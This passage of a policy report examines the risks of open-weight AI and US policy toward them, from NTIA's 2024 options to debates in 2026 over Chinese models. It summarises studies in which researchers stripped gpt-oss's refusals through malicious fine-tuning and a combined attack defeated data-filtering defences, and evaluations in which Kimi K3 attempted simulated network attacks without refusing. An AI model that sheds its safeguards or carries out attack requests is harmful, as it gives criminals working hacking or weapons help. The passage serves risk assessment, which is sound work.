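OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They removed the model's refusals with little loss of ability, then trained it further in biology and, separately, in hacking. They compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3.

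The altered model's biology scores rose substantially. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it still scored below o3 on three and one point above it on the fourth. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. Extra hacking training barely helped, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat.

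The study confirmed the critics' claim that a capable attacker can remove a model's refusals. It also found that this release added little to what was already available, as defenders of open weights would expect. OpenAI had an interest in that second result, but the comparison made its model's added risk look larger, because Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no extra training.

Wallace and colleagues also identified a weakness in the marginal-risk argument. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass the marginal-risk test while the total risk climbs. They therefore said that developers must also consider absolute risk.

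Studies that found little added risk can also become outdated as models improve. In a 2025 laboratory trial, language models did not make novices better at biological work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This does not show that novices would now succeed, but it makes the 2025 trial, and the earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues cited, weaker evidence about current models.

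### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer could also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI and AISI tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which automated filters had removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

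The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and performed as well as unfiltered models on other topics. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. This helps open developers because the protection stays with the weights. However, the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and a combined attack defeated every defence the researchers tried.

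Removing only part of the biological data from a model's training may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

Filtering has also proved less dependable in specialised models. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reported in October on models trained on protein data, which developers typically release with open weights. Removing viral proteins from the data reduced the models' ability with viruses and left other abilities largely intact, but fine-tuning could restore the lost ability. The underlying study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), describes robustly protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem. On present evidence, the critics are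 right that no safeguard reliably survives release, though filtering makes some misuse much harder.

### Cyberattacks and the Chinese models

The findings on hacking have changed most since 2024. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the model with leading American closed models and with GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

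| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting known flaws in Chrome's software | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | step 11 | step 17 | step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on the target in any of the 41 exploit tasks. The leading American models did so in 20 on average, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, so the result applies at most to small, poorly protected organisations.

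The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. The closed models' much greater capability in these figures therefore supports the marginal-risk reply less than it first appears to. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and a criminal may do more damage with a weaker model that carries out his requests than with a stronger one that blocks them.

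Cost matters too, because attackers can afford more attempts when each one is cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Safeguards barely hindered the tests of the two Chinese models.

Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for one kind of cyber risk was reasonable in 2024, but it no longer supports a general claim that open models add little risk. Their assumption about defenders still has some support, since defenders can use the stronger closed models first, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to contain a breach. But automated tests cannot show whether attackers or defenders benefit more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that these tests capture little of the trial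 and error in real misuse.

Researchers increasingly want developers to look for the worst case before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats testing maliciously fine-tuned versions as a necessary step. Such tests are the most direct response to NTIA's warning, but they help only if someone is willing to act on the results. The two governments published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They found that the model was well behind the frontier but could attack a weak network and did not refuse to try. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot later published the weights.

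## What was asked of the US government and what it decided

In July 2024 NTIA recommended not restricting open model weights for now, while preparing to do so if evidence of danger appeared. This was close to what Mozilla wanted, but many other organisations had asked for the same thing. The Trump administration has since gone further by promoting American open models, and the dispute in Washington is now mostly about Chinese ones.

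### The options NTIA compared

NTIA set out three possible policies in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of its July 2024 report. The government could restrict weights by banning the publication of certain models, controlling their export, licensing the companies that receive them, or making developers widen access in stages. Restrictions might keep a model trained on biological data away from someone planning an attack, and stop rival states from building on American work. But they would shut out safety researchers, could push investment and talent abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar models. A rule based on size would also miss some existing harms, because people make sexual images of children with open models far smaller than those the executive order's definition covers.

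Alternatively, the government could leave weights available and build up the staff and tests it needs to spot a dangerous model and respond. Monitoring gives the government more time and lets it write narrower rules later. It also costs money and burdens companies, especially small ones, and NTIA admitted that a badly run programme could waste public funds without reducing the risks much.

The most permissive policy was to accept or promote openness, for instance through subsidies and government purchasing. Developers would face the fewest rules, but officials would learn less about new risks. A model that created new biological or cyber threats could reach "a wide range of actors, from foreign nations to amateur technologists".

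Mozilla's requests fell between monitoring and promotion. It asked for evidence before restrictions, a focus on applications and public funding for research. In its reply to the NTIA report, it also asked for investment in the upkeep of open source AI and a role for the federal agencies that protect civil rights, promote competition and advance science. The choice of agencies matters because an export-control office will tend to see a model as something to keep from adversaries, while a civil rights office may want outsiders to be able to audit it.

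A government could avoid premature restrictions simply by doing nothing. Mozilla's other requests needed money and staff.

### NTIA's decision, step by step

NTIA chose monitoring, and recommended that the government proceed in three steps.

1. **Collect evidence.** The government should encourage audits of advanced models, and require them where it has the authority. NTIA was especially interested in closed models that were ahead of open ones, because they show what open models may soon be able to do. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before anyone publishes their weights. For each risk, officials should choose measurable indicators, a threshold and a set of possible responses.
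2. **Evaluate it.** Officials should track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best within that period.
3. **Act if necessary.** Once a risk crosses its threshold, and the marginal risks substantially outweigh the benefits, the government should consider intervening. It could restrict weights, or choose another remedy such as controls on physical materials or better filters for scam emails.

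In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told NTIA that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones. The company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta said no general estimate was possible. In 2026 the average gap is about four months, which leaves little time to detect a danger, agree on a response and write a rule.

NTIA also warned against using a model's size as a measure of its danger. Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests, even though only the 70B model was big enough to meet the executive order's definition.

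An appendix shows how officials might handle the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. They would ask how much expertise the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If only someone with a specialised doctorate could do it, the only option listed is to restrict the materials. If a hobbyist could do it with materials that are already heavily regulated, the only option listed is to restrict the models. NTIA offered this as an illustration, not policy, but it was clearly willing to consider limits on weights.

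### How far the decision matched Mozilla's requests

Mozilla welcomed NTIA's recommendation against immediate restrictions, its focus on marginal risk and its treatment of openness as a spectrum. But Mozilla got only part of what it wanted on regulating applications. NTIA agreed that harms are often best addressed downstream of the weights, though it kept restrictions on models as an option. In its reply, Mozilla did not mention compulsory audits or licences for releasing models, the parts of NTIA's report that least fit Mozilla's position.

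On funding, NTIA supported outside research and suggested subsidies for open models, such as the National AI Research Resource, which provides researchers with computing power. It also wanted the government to consult experts, including civil rights scholars. Mozilla repeated its requests for investment and for the involvement of particular agencies, which suggests it thought NTIA had not gone far enough.

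There is no good evidence that Mozilla changed the outcome, though NTIA staff did use its comment, one of the 332 that NTIA counted. NTIA's endnotes cite Mozilla for the argument that open models make it cheaper to switch suppliers, and for its concession that openness alone would not make the AI market competitive. They also cite its suggestion that the First Amendment might protect sharing weights, alongside an article by Rozenshtein arguing that there is no general right to distribute them.

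NTIA listed Mozilla among 17 commenters that made much the same point about marginal risk, including Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. NTIA had already raised the marginal-risk comparison in its request for comment. Its citations are to Mozilla's institutional submission, so they are not evidence that Marda personally influenced NTIA.

### "Public AI" and the limits of openness

Two months after the NTIA report, Mozilla published *Public AI* (2024), with Marda among the authors. They argued for a publicly minded alternative to commercial AI, with three features:

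- **Public goods:** shared resources, such as computing power, datasets and models, that anyone can use and build on.
- **Public orientation:** development that starts from people's needs, especially those that the market neglects.
- **Public use:** priority for applications that serve the public interest but that companies have little reason to build, or should not control.

The proposal called for investment throughout the AI stack, not only in models. Publishing weights supplies only one of the public goods it lists, and does not lead anyone to build a tool for people who cannot pay. A government that only protected the right to publish weights would therefore carry out a small part of the proposal.

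One of Mozilla's later examples shows that public orientation can conflict with openness. In his introduction to Mozilla's September 2026 survey, Krikorian described a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The project serves these communities partly by limiting what outsiders may do with the data.

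### From Biden's order to Trump's Action Plan

NTIA could only advise, and the government had little time to follow its advice. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies training the largest models report their activities, security measures and safety tests to the government. The proposal would not have stopped anyone from publishing weights. Mozilla filed institutional comments on it in October.

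In January 2025 the Bureau issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open-weight models. This addressed the fear of Mozilla's coalition that the government would control published weights. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, before the reporting rule was final, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the export rule.

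The new administration then asked for ideas for an AI plan, and Mozilla sent a response in March. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, firmly favored promoting openness. It left the decision to publish a model to the developer and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It recommended easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and assigned NTIA to help small businesses adopt open models.

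Like Mozilla, the White House argued that open models let start-ups avoid depending on a closed provider, let organisations keep sensitive data to themselves, and help academic research. But it also wanted American open models, rather than Chinese ones, to become the world's standard. The two differed sharply on civil rights. The plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on AI risk, while Mozilla had wanted civil rights agencies to help make policy on openness.

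The plan kept part of NTIA's monitoring idea under another name. It assigned CAISI to evaluate American and foreign models for security risks, and CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 produced the kind of evidence NTIA wanted.

### The 2026 debate over a ban

Chinese companies build most of the popular open models, so curbs on them would affect many American developers. In 2025 officials considered several, according to anonymous sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

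- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off US access without a licence.
- It also circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.
- The White House considered allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
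- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese labs.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation stopped all of these. Diplomacy was an obstacle as well as support for open models. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and many other companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

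In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea of banning open models. By then some opponents of restrictions had left the White House, and security hawks had become more vocal. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source told Axios that those labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for a ban.

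Mozilla made a similar accusation in 2024. This is somewhat better evidence for it, but the evidence comes from one anonymous source and a critic of the labs. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Opponents of a ban have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*.

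Within days, officials began to treat open weights as a separate issue from how Chinese companies had allegedly trained their models. They accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but said covert distillation on an industrial scale was unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for companies whose conduct amounted to theft.

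This distinction lets the government punish a company without objecting to the publication of weights, but it has little to do with the security case against open models. An attacker can misuse a model whether or not its developer copied someone else's work, and a rule against theft would not cover a dangerous model trained honestly.

### The August framework and current policy

On 4 August the White House gave AI companies a framework for testing their most capable models before release. It followed a June executive order that allowed the government to access certain models up to 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Companies voluntarily submit closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

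The framework does not cover American open-weight models. Its text explicitly says that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). However, Xinhua reported that people familiar with the framework said open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped. The White House does not plan to publish the text, so the public has to rely on press accounts.

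Testing closed models first fits NTIA's advice, but NTIA also wanted the government to decide which open models needed testing before release, which the framework does not require. The framework was never likely to reach Chinese labs, which have little reason to cooperate. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost".

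In September Krikorian wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". He was right that no ban followed, but the debate had been about Chinese models, and officials had not ruled out acting against them later. According to the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Zhou describes a policy of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors instead.

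Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department could pressure a developer or a large hosting company far more easily than it could find every private copy.

In November the administration was considering a milder measure, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites. Airbnb, for example, would have to post that it uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from relying on Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

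Congress may act separately. Two Republican House committee chairs are investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. Another Republican, Bill Huizenga, has sponsored a bill that would use sanctions and other measures to punish the extraction of closed American models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. As of Reuters' report on 18 November, the administration had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, and American businesses could still download and use those companies' open models.
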